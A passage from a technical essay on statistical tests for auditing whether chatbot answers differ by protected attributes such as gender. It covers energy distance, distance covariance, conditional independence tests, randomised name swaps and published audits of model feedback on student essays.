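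| Distance covariance | 0.994 | 0.346 | 0.824 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel | 0.998 | 0.361 | 0.918 |
| HSIC, Laplacian kernel | 1.000 | 0.779 | 1.000 |
| Sum of distance covariances over pairs of coordinates | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* that distance correlation can detect nonlinear dependence between two vectors, with power approaching one as the sample size n grows, if the dimension grows more slowly than √n. They assume that the first vector has a symmetric distribution, that each of its coordinates depends on only a fixed number of neighbours, and that each coordinate of the second vector is a symmetric function, such as the square, of the matching coordinate in the first. In their simulations with independent coordinates, power was 0.82 with 100 observations in 20 dimensions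 and 0.96 with 160 observations in 26 dimensions.

The two results concern different ranges of sample size, so they don't conflict. With 1,000 dimensions, Zhu and colleagues' theorem applies to samples well below 32, and Gao and colleagues' theorem applies to samples well above a million. An audit with 300 answers falls between them. Neither theorem covers a binary protected attribute, since both require the dimensions of the embedding and the attribute to grow together. Gao and colleagues leave open how much power the test has when only one grows.

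Zhu and Shao's theorems fit an audit of two groups better. The theorems show that energy and MMD permutation tests reach full power if the squared difference in averages, or the difference in variances, stays above zero when averaged over the coordinates. If both differences, summed over the coordinates, are small compared with √(m/(n₁n₂)), where m is the dimension and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, the tests do no better than chance as the samples grow slowly. With fixed sample sizes, power also falls to chance if the covariances nearly match. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) likewise finds that Euclidean energy distance detects only differences in averages and total variance.

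The result for growing samples requires weakly dependent coordinates and a product n₁n₂ that is small compared with the dimension. With 100 answers per group, the product is 10,000, ten times a dimension of 1,000, so the condition fails even if the coordinates are independent. The result therefore doesn't establish that other differences are undetectable in such a sample. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) cites work by Yan and Zhang on this intermediate case, where the differences a test can detect depend on the kernel and on how fast the sample grows relative to the dimension.

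### Correlated coordinates, dominant coordinates and scaling

Real embeddings are unlikely to have nearly independent coordinates, because an encoder computes all of them from the same text. Correlation weakens concentration. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, their effective dimension is

k = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²).

The effective dimension k equals the number of coordinates when they are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and it is 1 when all embeddings lie on a line. For normally distributed data, the standard deviation of the distances is about 1/√(2k) of their average, so distances vary relatively more when k is small. Correlation between coordinates lowers k, and in a table from Zhu and colleagues it raised the power of distance covariance from 0.346 to 0.824.

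A few dominant coordinates can make some differences easier to detect and others harder. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 1,000 and the other 999 have a variance of 1. The effective dimension is then about 4, so distances vary widely and the test can detect differences of shape in the dominant coordinate. But the noise from that coordinate makes differences elsewhere harder to find. A difference in averages among the other coordinates has to be about 5.6 times as large for the test to detect it as it would if all variances were 1.

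Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation keeps high-variance coordinates from dominating the distances. The p-value stays valid if the auditor computes the standard deviations from all answers together, without using the group labels. But rescaling can also make the distances concentrate again, and it gives coordinates that contain mostly noise the same weight as informative ones. The auditor should therefore choose the scaling before running the test.

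If every embedding is scaled to length 1, a group's total variance is 1 − |μ|², where μ is its average embedding. Two groups with the same average must then have the same total variance, so a difference in total variance alone, one of the two differences that remain detectable when distances concentrate, is no longer possible. The tests can still detect that a chatbot's answers to men are more varied, because more variation around the same direction makes the men's average embedding shorter.

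Answers can all have high cosine similarity because their embeddings share a large vector, which cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another, so high similarity is not a sign that distances are concentrated. Distances are less concentrated when answers form distinct clumps, because distances within clumps differ from distances between them. If women and men receive answers from these clumps in different proportions, their average embeddings usually differ too, and the test has a good chance of detecting the difference.

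### Checking the distances in an audit

An auditor can measure concentration by dividing the standard deviation of all pairwise distances by their average. If this ratio is c, the effective dimension is roughly 1/(2c²), so a ratio of 2% corresponds to about 1,250 dimensions, 10% to 50 and 20% to about 12. The second-order term in the expansion is typically about c/2 times the first-order term, or 1% of it when c is 2%. As the ratio gets smaller, the test gets closer to a comparison of averages, with no natural cut-off.

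A more direct check is to compute the statistic twice for each shuffle, once with Euclidean distance and once with squared Euclidean distance. The squared version detects only differences in averages. If the two sets of values have a correlation close to 1, the two tests will nearly always agree, and the energy test is in practice a test of averages.

The earlier check raises every salary in a random half of one group's answers. The auditor can also run a version that raises some salaries in that half and lowers others by the same amount, which leaves the average nearly unchanged. If the test rarely detects a difference between the two halves, it would probably also miss a model that gives one group more erratic salary advice. Unlike the ratio c, this check includes the effects of the encoder and the sample size.

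### How much a comparison of averages would miss

If protected attributes mostly shift the average embedding, losing sensitivity to other differences matters less. Classifiers that predict a group from an embedding can help show whether this is the case. With unlimited data, a linear classifier trained with the standard logistic loss achieves a lower loss than a constant prediction exactly when the two groups have different average embeddings. A nonlinear classifier can also use other differences, so its advantage over a linear one indicates how much a comparison of averages would miss.

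*Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) compared how well a linear layer and a small neural network predict labels from embeddings, using eight datasets and 11 families of models. The labels included the gender of a biography's pronouns, African-American English dialect and the identity groups that a text mentions or attacks. The linear layer was slightly better overall, by 0.079 standard deviations. For gender in biographies, both were close to perfect with nearly every model.

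The exceptions were Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, where the neural network did better by 0.47 standard deviations, and dialect, where it did better by 0.55. These gains were small in absolute terms, at most about 0.1 for any family of models on a score from 0 to 1. The Jigsaw advantage persisted when the researchers tested the trained classifiers on other datasets, so it was probably not just overfitting. Jigsaw also had 10 to 20 times as many training examples as two of the other datasets, so the network may have missed nonlinear differences elsewhere for lack of data.

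These results suggest that a comparison of averages would miss little when texts explicitly mention a group. They are weaker evidence about chatbot answers, which may never mention gender and differ only in a salary or the order of a list. The study also measured whether a classifier can find a group in labelled text, not whether a few hundred answers are enough to detect a small shift in the average.

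OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models generally gave the best results, but on dialect their embeddings did no better than random guessing. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the final embeddings may not retain information about dialect.

### Testing coordinates separately

Using Manhattan distance is equivalent to adding up the energy distances of single coordinates, which avoids the averaging that causes concentration. Zhu and Shao simulated groups whose coordinates had the same means and variances but different shapes, such as a bell curve and a uniform distribution. Of the energy and MMD tests they compared, only the Manhattan version could detect the difference. Manhattan distance can therefore be more powerful in high dimensions, even though it lacks strong negative type.

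The componentwise statistic loses little signal when the dependence is linear. For normally distributed vectors with uncorrelated coordinates, Zhu and colleagues prove that it keeps at least 79% of the signal of ordinary distance covariance.

How well the method detects a difference depends heavily on how the difference lines up with the coordinates. In the example with two clumps and 100 answers per group, the Manhattan energy distance is about six times its sampling noise if the clumps lie along one coordinate axis, but less than a tenth of the noise if the same separation is spread evenly over all 1,000 coordinates. In a related example from Gao and colleagues, a single variable depends on the squared sum of all coordinates, and the joint test clearly outperforms the componentwise one. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* proposes grouping coordinates,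 which detects differences within a group but not those that involve many groups at once.

The auditor can also run the energy test on only the directions in which the pooled answers vary most. This would work in the example with two clumps, because the variance along the line between them is 13.5, compared with 1 in every other direction. The p-value stays valid because finding the directions doesn't use the labels. But the test misses any difference confined to the directions the auditor drops.

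### Nearest neighbours and optimal matching

*High-dimensional two-sample testing* (Ghosh, Sherkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearest-neighbour tests often perform poorly in high dimensions when groups differ more in spread than in average. Suppose women's answers have a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 independent coordinates and men's have a variance of 2. Distances are about 44.7 between two women's answers, 54.8 between a woman's and a man's, and 63.2 between two men's. Almost every answer in either group then has a woman's answer as its nearest neighbour. The neighbour's group therefore doesn't help predict the answer's own group, and the coefficient of Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis is close to zero. The energy distance does detect the difference, because it is 1.6 and the noise with 100 answers per group is only about 0.02.

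Ghosh and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem. It assigns every answer another answer as its partner, uses each answer as a partner exactly once, and minimises the total distance. The men's answers then can't all be matched with the same few women's answers. Replacing two cross-group matches with one match inside each group reduces the total by about the energy distance, which is twice the between-group distance minus the two within-group distances. The test rejects when unusually few matches are between groups.

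They also found that Deb and Sen's version of the energy test, which matches embeddings to points spread evenly over a cube, loses power rapidly as dimension grows. With 20 observations per group, this happened even when every coordinate's average differed by half a standard deviation. When one group had twice the variance of the other, the test's power stayed near 0.05 in every dimension they tried, up to 2,048. In high dimensions, all ways of matching the embeddings to the cube fit nearly equally well, so the best match is almost arbitrary.

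### Classifiers and learned kernels

A classifier-based test trains a classifier on some of the answers to predict the group, then counts its correct predictions on the rest. With 100 held-out answers split equally between two groups, 59 correct predictions are enough to reject independence at the 0.05 threshold. In a learned-kernel test, the auditor uses part of the data to choose the kernel's width, or a weight for each coordinate, and runs an MMD permutation test on the rest. Both methods can learn to concentrate on the few directions in which the groups differ, whereas a fixed distance gives weight to all directions.

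Splitting the data reduces power when the difference is simple. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 0.05 standard deviations in each of 1,000 independent coordinates, and the auditor has 100 answers per group. An energy test rejects about 85% of the time. The auditor could instead use a linear classifier that assigns each answer to the group with the nearer average. Trained on half the answers and tested on the other half, it rejects about 43% of the time. The auditor can avoid the split by using cross-validation on all the answers, but then has to retrain the classifier after every shuffle of the labels.

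The choice of classifier also limits what the test can find. A linear classifier fails on the two clumps because the averages are equal. A nonlinear one can succeed, but only with enough training answers to find the right direction among 1,000.

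## Separating the effect of the group from the effect of the content

A test can correctly reject independence even when a chatbot treats both groups the same. Suppose a company gives an auditor a log of real conversations with its chatbot. In the log, 70% of women's questions are about renting and 30% are about tax, while for men the shares are reversed. The chatbot answers each question the same way whoever asks it, but the women's and men's answers still have different distributions because the two groups asked about different things. The energy distance between the groups is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16 times the energy distance between answers about renting and answers about tax, so with enough conversations the test will reject independence.

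What the auditor needs here is a test of conditional independence. With C as the content to hold fixed, the earlier null hypothesis becomes, for every value c of the content,

P(Z ∈ B | A = a, C = c) = P(Z ∈ B | A = b, C = c).

Ignoring content can also hide a real difference. Suppose women and men each ask two questions equally often, and the encoder records only whether an answer is cautious or bold. The chatbot answers women cautiously on the first question and boldly on the second, and does the reverse for men. Each group receives half cautious and half bold answers, so the embeddings are independent of gender. Within each question, however, gender determines whether the answer is cautious or bold. Several of the methods below fail on this reversal example.

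### When the same questions recur

If many people ask exactly the same question, the auditor can shuffle the group labels only among the answers to that question, as with shared prompts. The p-value is then valid under conditional independence for any statistic. One sensible statistic is the sum of the energy distances computed separately for each question, which detects the reversal that a pooled energy distance misses.

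Shuffling group labels within each question has no effect when only one group asked that question, so those conversations contribute nothing to the test. If a log contains 10,000 conversations but only 300 of them ask a question that someone in the other group asked in exactly the same words, the test depends on those 300.

The auditor could make larger strata by grouping questions into topics, but this changes the hypothesis to independence given the topic rather than the question. Within "health", women may ask more about pregnancy and men more about the prostate. A test that shuffles labels within "health" can therefore reject independence even if the chatbot ignores gender, just as the test on the whole log can. To describe the questions more finely, the auditor might use their embeddings as the content, but then almost every question is unique, so almost every stratum has only one label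 and shuffling within it changes nothing.

### The impossibility theorem

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that no test can solve this problem in general. For any sample size and any threshold α, a test that rejects with probability at most α under every conditionally independent distribution with continuous content also rejects with probability at most α under every dependent one. The auditor would do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. Only the content has to be continuous, so the theorem covers comparisons between two groups.

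*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why conditional independence is hard to test. Two variables each equal the thirtieth decimal place of the conditioning variable C plus some noise. They look strongly dependent and C looks irrelevant to both, but C accounts for all of their dependence.

The thirtieth decimal of a question's embedding might tend to be high for women and low for men, and the chatbot's answers might depend on that decimal. Women and men who appear to ask the same question would then get different answers, but conditional independence would still hold, because the content fully explains the difference. A chatbot that responded directly to gender could produce data that look the same. A test that rejects conditional independence for the second chatbot will therefore also reject it for the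 first, which is a false positive. Checking the thirtieth decimal doesn't solve the problem, since the pattern could be in the fortieth or follow some other rule. According to He and colleagues' summary of the proof, for every test and every conditionally dependent distribution, there is a conditionally independent distribution that the test can't distinguish from it.

The theorem applies even to dependent distributions that are not close to any conditionally independent one. Shah and Peters show that, for bounded data, some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. But the event changes from one conditionally independent distribution to the next, and no single test can detect differences in all of these events.

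Computers usually store embeddings to about seven significant digits, which makes the content discrete, so the theorem does not strictly apply. This helps an auditor little if each question occurs only once, because there are no repeated questions to compare across groups.

A more realistic case of the blind spot would arise if women hedged more when they wrote and the chatbot gave plainer answers to hedged questions. The answers would then be independent of gender given the exact wording, but not given only the topic. An encoder that loses details of the wording, such as hedging, would make the test reject independence. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on whether the auditor regards hedging as part of the content.

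### Weaker guarantees

Many useful tests don't meet the theorem's standard. The ordinary t-test for a zero mean, for example, has only a pointwise guarantee. For each distribution with finite variance, its false-positive rate approaches the threshold as the sample grows, but no single sample size brings the rate close to the threshold for all such distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, asks whether conditional independence can be tested with this weaker guarantee.

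Sutherland proves that for any test with a pointwise guarantee, and any ε > 0, there is a dependent distribution for which the limiting power is at most α + ε. So no such test can detect every dependence, however much data the auditor collects. The result holds even if all the dependent distributions have smooth densities. It contradicts two published claims of tests that detect every dependence. The proof of one was already known to be wrong, and the argument for the other has a gap that one of its authors has acknowledged.

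On the positive side, Sutherland constructs a test with a pointwise guarantee that does better than chance against every dependence. It estimates a measure Δ of conditional dependence and rejects with a probability that rises with the estimate. In the limit, the probability of rejection is

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ),

where δ is a cut-off that the auditor chooses. With α = 0.05, a dependence half as large as δ is detected 52.5% of the time, and anything at or above δ is always detected. Letting δ shrink to zero as the sample grows would detect every dependence eventually, but then for some conditionally independent distribution the false-positive rate comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again.

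An auditor with 2,000 answers can't take much from a pointwise guarantee. It doesn't exclude a false-positive rate of 55% at that sample size.

### Why tests based on regression fail in practice

The theorem doesn't explain why conditional tests so often give false positives on ordinary data, because a real chatbot is unlikely to respond to the thirtieth decimal of an embedding. He et al. trace these false positives to regression error.

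Most of these tests predict the attribute from the content, predict the embedding from the content, and check whether the prediction errors, called residuals, are related. Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, averages the products of the residuals. It requires the product of the two mean squared prediction errors to be small compared with 1/n. With 1,000 answers, two equally accurate regressions would each need a mean squared error well below 0.03.

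The test can falsely reject independence if both regressions make errors on the same questions. Suppose the regressions underestimate both the chance that the asker is a woman and the warmth of the answer by 0.1 on half of the questions, and overestimate both by 0.1 on the other half. The average product of the residuals is then 0.01 even if the chatbot ignores gender. If warmth has a standard deviation of 1 given the question, and the groups are of similar size, a test at the 0.05 threshold falsely rejects about 10% of the time with 1,000 answers, about half the time with 10,000, and nearly always with 100,000. More test data makes the problem worse unless the regressions improve too. Fitting the regressions on separate data doesn't remove the shared error.

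He and colleagues study the kernel conditional independence test (KCI), which applies the same plan to kernel features. In one simulation, its false-positive rate was 21% when the same coordinates of the content drove both the regressions and the dependence, and 10% when different coordinates did. They also prove that if the auditor knew the true conditional averages, a version of the test would be valid at every sample size and would detect any fixed dependence given enough data, so the difficulty lies entirely in estimating those averages.

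KCI also needs a kernel that determines which questions count as similar. In the reversal example, the products of the residuals are positive for one question and negative for the other, so their plain average is zero. KCI can still detect the dependence if its kernel compares residuals mainly between similar questions. He et al. show how to choose the kernel's width to maximise power, but this method can select the width at which regression errors look most like a real effect. In their simulations, some widths sharply raised the false-positive rate when the regressions had 200 training observations, but none did with 1,000.

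### Three assumptions that restore power

Sutherland lists three situations in which good tests exist. In the first, the content is discrete, so the same questions recur. In the second, the distribution of answers and groups changes only gradually with the content, so the auditor can use similar questions in place of identical ones. In the third, the auditor knows the distribution of the attribute given the content.

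The second assumption justifies a local permutation test, which sorts similar questions into bins and shuffles labels within each bin. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the auditor choose the bins after seeing the questions, but not the answers or groups. They bound how far the false-positive rate can exceed the threshold. For bins of two questions, the excess is at most

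4 × Σ (difference in answers × difference in groups),

where the sum runs over the pairs. Each difference is a total variation distance, the largest gap between two distributions in the probability of any event. The first compares the distributions of answers to the two questions, and the second compares the chances that a woman asked them.

Suppose 1,000 questions form 500 pairs, and both differences are 0.02 in every pair. The bound on the excess false-positive rate is then 4 × 500 × 0.0004 = 0.8, which is too large to be useful. If both differences are 0.005, the bound is 0.05, so a test at the 0.05 threshold has a false-positive rate of at most 0.10, and the true rate may be much lower. Because the bound multiplies the two differences, a small one can offset a large one. If a woman is equally likely to have asked either question in every pair, the test is exactly valid however much the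 answers differ.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under smoothness conditions, using pairs instead of larger bins reduces power by at most a constant factor. But a pair of questions from two women provides no information about the effect of gender, so most pairs are uninformative in a log dominated by one group.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem. When the content is a single number, the average product of the two differences shrinks to zero for any distribution with densities, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so an auditor can't tell from the data alone whether 1,000 questions are enough. With embeddings of several hundred dimensions, even the nearest question may not be very similar.

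### Distance measures that adjust for content

Conditional distance covariance extends the earlier statistic. For each question c, the auditor gives more weight to answers whose questions are close to c, computes dCov² with these weights, and averages the result over c. In the reversal example, with a distance of 1 between cautious and bold answers, dCov² is 0.25 for each question. In the population, the measure is zero only under conditional independence, but its estimate depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance from c. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* that such settings can be brittle in an audit.

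Partial distance correlation, which Székely and Rizzo introduced, avoids those settings. It treats the centred table of distances as a long vector and subtracts the part that is proportional to the table for the content. If R_ZA, R_ZC and R_AC are the distance correlations between embedding and attribute, embedding and content, and attribute and content, it equals

(R_ZA − R_ZC R_AC) / √((1 − R_ZC²)(1 − R_AC²)).

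The formula for partial distance correlation has the same form as the one for ordinary partial correlation, and it has the same limitations when used to test conditional independence. In the reversal example, the chatbot answers every question according to gender, but the partial distance correlation is zero because any two of the three variables are independent, which makes all three distance correlations zero.

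Partial distance correlation can also err in the opposite direction, staying well above zero when the answer depends only on the question. For example, suppose a chatbot receives three equally common questions, located at −1, 0 and 1 on a scale. Women ask 80% of the questions at 0 and 20% of those at −1 and at 1. The chatbot ignores gender and gives one answer at 0 and another at both −1 and 1. Answer and gender are therefore independent given the question, but their distance correlation is 0.33, and adjusting for the question only lowers it to a partial distance correlation of 0.32. The adjustment removes so little because it can subtract only a multiple of the distances between questions, and those distances are largest between −1 and 1, where the answers are identical.

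A permutation test doesn't fix this problem. If the auditor shuffles labels across all questions, the p-value is for the wrong null hypothesis, and a partial distance correlation of 0.32 will look significant in any reasonably large sample.

### CONDOR, an audit of rankings

Ferrara and colleagues replace the proportional adjustment with a more flexible one. Their method, CONDOR, tests whether a ranking of people, such as job applicants, depends on protected attributes once task-relevant characteristics are held fixed. It is for cases where the auditor can see the people's characteristics and the final order but can't query the system that produced the ranking.

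1. Compute kernel similarities between every two applicants for their task-relevant characteristics, their protected attributes and their ranks.
2. Remove what the characteristics can predict from the other two tables. If K is the table of similarities in characteristics, the method multiplies each of the other tables on both sides by I − K(K + nεI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant, 0.001 by default.
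3. Turn the remaining similarities into distances and compute their distance correlation, which Ferrara and colleagues call the Protected Attribution Score.
4. Fit a model that predicts the protected attributes from the characteristics, draw 1,000 artificial sets of attributes from it, and recompute the score for each. The p-value is the share of artificial scores that are at least as large as the real one.

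The last step is called a conditional randomisation test. It is exact if the auditor knows the true distribution of the attributes given the characteristics. In an audit of real applicants, the auditor has to estimate this distribution, so the test is no longer guaranteed to be exact. The count used to calculate the p-value also excludes the real labelling, so the p-value can be zero.

Ferrara and colleagues tested CONDOR on synthetic rankings, on real data with a planted influence of the protected attribute, and on real rankings from opaque systems. They report that it outperformed KCI, partial distance correlation and an estimator based on information theory. However, its score can miss some dependence on the protected attribute. The third step uses squared kernel distances, and centring them reduces the numerator of the score to the squared size of an average product of residuals. If a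 system moves women up among applicants with a degree and down by a matching amount among those without one, the products can cancel, making the score zero.

The researchers also pair CONDOR with an unconditional test. If neither test rejects, the system passes. If only the unconditional test rejects, they attribute the dependence to an indirect influence through task-relevant characteristics. If the conditional test rejects, they diagnose direct discrimination. This last diagnosis is reliable only if the auditor has recorded every characteristic that legitimately affects the ranking. For example, if the employer values a certificate that is missing from the data and that men hold more often, the conditional test can reject even though the system never used gender.

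### Tests for objects in metric spaces

In two papers from 2026, the embedding, the attribute and the content can be any objects with distances between them, so an auditor could use texts as the content without choosing an encoder for them.

*Distance Profile Embedding for Independence and Conditional Independence Testing of Random Objects* (Tan, Li and Xue, 2026) describes each object by its distances to reference objects. Under mild conditions, this description loses no information, even for distances that lack negative type. The test removes the effect of the content with a kernel regression and measures the dependence that remains. It assumes that the relationships with the content are smooth, and the auditor must set a constant that controls how closely the regression follows the data.

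*Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* (Zhang, Yang and Shao, 2026) presents a test that requires distances of negative type. The method turns the distances into coordinates and trains two neural networks to generate samples from the conditional distribution of each variable given the content. The test statistic compares the real data with what would be expected under conditional independence, as estimated from those samples. The test's validity depends mainly on the product of the two networks' errors, so a very accurate network can compensate for a less accurate one.

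They compared their test with Tan and colleagues' test and with SGCM, a kernel test by Miyazaki and Uematsu, on simulated data in which conditional independence held. Each run used 2,000 observations and a threshold of 0.05. The ranges in the table cover different settings of each test.

| Dimensions of the content | Zhang and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | SGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5–7.0% | 3.6–4.8% | 5.0–37.8% |
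| 5 | 6.3–6.6% | 9.3–93.3% | 14.4–65.9% |
| 100 | 7.5–7.8% | 100% | 100% |

With 100-dimensional content, the two rival tests rejected in every run. Doubling the sample lowered the rejection rate of Zhang and colleagues' test to about 6%, while SGCM still rejected every time. These results matter for text audits because a question's embedding usually has well over 100 dimensions. But the simulation favored the neural networks, because the variables depended on the content only through one weighted sum of its 100 coordinates, which a network can learn easily. Real answers may not depend on questions so simply. With one-dimensional content, Tan and colleagues' test also had more power, detecting a moderate dependence 62–66% of the time, compared with 39–42% for the newer test.

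### CLEAR and feedback on model answers

An auditor can avoid regressing a whole embedding on the content. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, propose a test called CLEAR that needs only one regression, whose outcome is a single number. They apply it to feedback on language models rather than to protected attributes, for example to test whether a reply's embedding helps predict its average quality rating when its length and other recorded characteristics are held fixed.

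CLEAR predicts the rating from the recorded characteristics and computes residuals on data not used to fit the regression. It then links each reply to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and multiplies the residuals of each linked pair. If the embedding adds no information about the average rating, the products average zero. If similar replies tend to differ in the same direction from the ratings their length predicts, the products are mostly positive.

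To check for false positives, Liu and colleagues used real text embeddings and recorded characteristics from two datasets, but simulated feedback that depended only on the recorded characteristics. At the 5% threshold, some competing tests rejected in up to 81% of runs, while CLEAR rejected in 4.8% to 6.0%. The tests that rejected too often came from two families of methods that must learn how the embedding predicts the feedback, and the researchers then left both families out of the analysis of real feedback.

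CLEAR found that human quality ratings of 3,400 replies from the OpenAssistant dataset varied with the embedding after adjusting for length and the number of annotations (p = 0.002). It found the same for a Mistral model's preferences within 3,000 pairs of chatbot answers after adjusting for length and for which models wrote the answers (p = 0.0008). The result was not significant for human error labels on 1,000 mathematical solutions (p = 0.068).

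These tests check a hypothesis about conditional averages, which is weaker than conditional independence. But Liu and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses are equivalent when the outcome has only two values. An auditor could therefore make gender the outcome, predict it from the question, and check whether similar answers have similar residuals. If women ask 90% of the questions on some topic, and women are coded as 1 and men as 0, the residual is 0.1 for an answer to a woman and −0.9 for an answer to a man. Multiplying the residuals of two linked answers gives 0.01 for two women, −0.09 for a woman and a man, and 0.81 for two men. Under conditional independence, these pairs have probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, so the average product is zero.

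This use would still depend on an accurate regression of gender on the question. CLEAR is also weak when the direction of an effect changes with the content. Neighbouring answers to different questions then have residuals of opposite signs, and in the reversal example the products would cancel.

### Assigning the name at random

An auditor who can query the model can avoid these problems by choosing which value of the attribute each prompt signals. If a fair coin decides whether a prompt carries a woman's or a man's name, each has probability one half regardless of the content. The auditor then knows the distribution of the attribute given the content, which satisfies the third of Sutherland's assumptions.

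Suppose the auditor sends one prompt ten times, with five women's names and five men's names in random order. There are 252 equally likely ways to choose which five queries carry the women's names. If the names don't affect the chatbot's answers, the answers would have been the same under any of these assignments, so shuffling the labels within the prompt gives an exact p-value. Repeated names need the precautions described earlier. The auditor doesn't have to model how answers depend on prompts, so the number of dimensions in the content doesn't matter.

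Random assignment also prevents the difference in content seen in the conversation log, where one group asked more about renting. Any dependence between signal and embedding beyond chance is therefore an effect of the signal. If the statistic adds up the differences for each prompt, the test can also detect effects that reverse direction from one prompt to another.

Each shuffle has to reassign the labels the same way the auditor first assigned them. If the auditor gave women's names to 70% of the queries on one topic and 30% of those on another, redrawing every label with probability one half would again confuse the effect of the group with the effect of the topic.

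The content held fixed must also come before the signal. In a longer conversation, the chatbot's first reply may depend on the name, and the user's next message may depend on that reply. Comparing only conversations with similar second user messages could remove part of the name's effect, or create a dependence that the name didn't cause. The auditor can instead compare whole conversations, or use a fixed script for the user's side.

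### What a swapped name measures

A randomised name swap tests the effect of the names, not the effect of being a woman or a man. Random assignment gives every name the same chance of appearing in every prompt, but it doesn't give women's and men's names the same associations with age, class and race. If an auditor used women's names that were popular in the 1950s and men's names that were popular in the 2000s, a chatbot that adapts pension advice to age would fail the test. The names would have a real effect on the advice, but it would be a mistake to attribute that effect to gender. Matching each woman's name with a man's name that has similar age and class associations, and shuffling within these pairs, reduces the problem to the extent that the matching is accurate.

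An auditor can also vary the name and the stated gender separately, as the EQUITRIAGE audit does. Suppose a model assigns an urgency level to emergency patients from short written records. A gender-only swap changes only "female" to "male" and the pronouns to match, while a name-only swap changes only the name. If only the gender swap changes the urgency level, the associations of particular names can't be the reason. If replacing one woman's name with another changes it, the model is responding to something other than gender, such as the class or age that the name suggests. An auditor who changed the name and the gender together could not tell these cases apart.

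Swapping only the gender in a medical record can also change its clinical content. Abdominal pain could indicate an ectopic pregnancy in a thirty-year-old woman but not in a man, so a different urgency level may be correct. Some swaps also create contradictions, such as a pregnant patient described as male, which may affect the model's output. Random assignment establishes that the changed word caused the difference, but not whether a doctor should have ignored that word.

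Swaps also fail to detect the effects of writing style. In Van Koevering and Field's study, style changed the replies even though sign-off names had little effect on them. An audit of real conversations can detect style effects only if the auditor does not hold wording fixed as part of the content, and the auditor must then use one of the less reliable conditional tests.

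## What published audits of text and image models have found

No published audit appears to present an energy-distance or distance-covariance test of a protected attribute in a language model's outputs. One audit of gender cues probably uses what amounts to an energy test without calling it that, and several others use related statistics.

Two related audits use distance-based methods, but neither compares text embeddings across protected groups. CONDOR, the ranking audit, uses distance correlation on ranks instead of text. *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (2025) applies PERMANOVA to Euclidean distances between embedded answers, but it groups the answers by prompt language. PERMANOVA compares squared distances within and between groups, so with Euclidean distance it detects only differences in averages.

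### Feedback on school essays

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, had six models write feedback on 600 real student essays. In one experiment, they swapped gendered words in the essays, such as "he" for "she" and "cowboys" for "cowgirls". In another, they left the essays unchanged and described the student in the prompt as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. They embedded the feedback with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which has 3,072 dimensions. They then measured the average distance between two groups' feedback embeddings and compared it with the averages from 5,000 shuffles of the group labels.

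This statistic averages only the distances between groups, but comparing it with shuffled data also accounts for the two within-group terms of energy distance. The total distance among the pooled answers is the same in every shuffle, so larger distances between groups mean smaller distances within them. If each group has n answers and the average covers every pair across the groups, the observed average minus the mean of the shuffled averages equals the unbiased energy distance multiplied by (n − 1)/(4n − 2), or about a quarter of it.

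The formula in the paper averages distances only between corresponding answers, meaning feedback on the same essay, but the reported numbers don't fit that formula. When Du and colleagues sent 300 unchanged essays to GPT-5 mini a second time, the average distance between the two sets of feedback was 0.1610. The mean after shuffling, which mostly pairs feedback on different essays, was 0.1612. Two comments on one essay should be much closer together than two comments on different essays. Some differences of 0.0003 or less also have p-values below 0.05, although an average over only 300 pairs would vary by about 0.002. Averaging over all 90,000 pairs would explain both results and would make the test an energy test.

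The table gives the observed average cosine distance minus the shuffled mean. Every positive value has a p-value below 0.001, and no negative value is significant.

| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | John compared with Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0094 | −0.0002 | 0.0070 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0091 | −0.0013 | 0.0164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0084 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
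| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.0076 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0107 | −0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0075 | −0.0003 | 0.0295 |

If the average covers all pairs, the energy distance between the John and Emily feedback is about 0.12 for Llama and 0.03 for GPT-5 mini. This design should produce small negative values when the cue has no effect, because both groups contain feedback on the same essays and so resemble each other more than two random halves would. Euclidean distance gave nearly the same results.

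The positive values are harder to interpret. Feedback that quotes a swapped essay will contain "she" where the original feedback has "he", and feedback addressed to Emily may contain her name. Either can move the average embedding without changing the advice. But quotation doesn't explain why only one direction of swap had an effect, a contrast Du and colleagues call surprising. They also read samples of the feedback and found more language that supports students' autonomy under male cues and more controlling language under female cues. An auditor could measure how much of the shift comes from repeated words by masking names, pronouns and swapped terms before embedding the feedback. The second experiment is also complicated by its prompt, which changes the type of school along with the student's gender.

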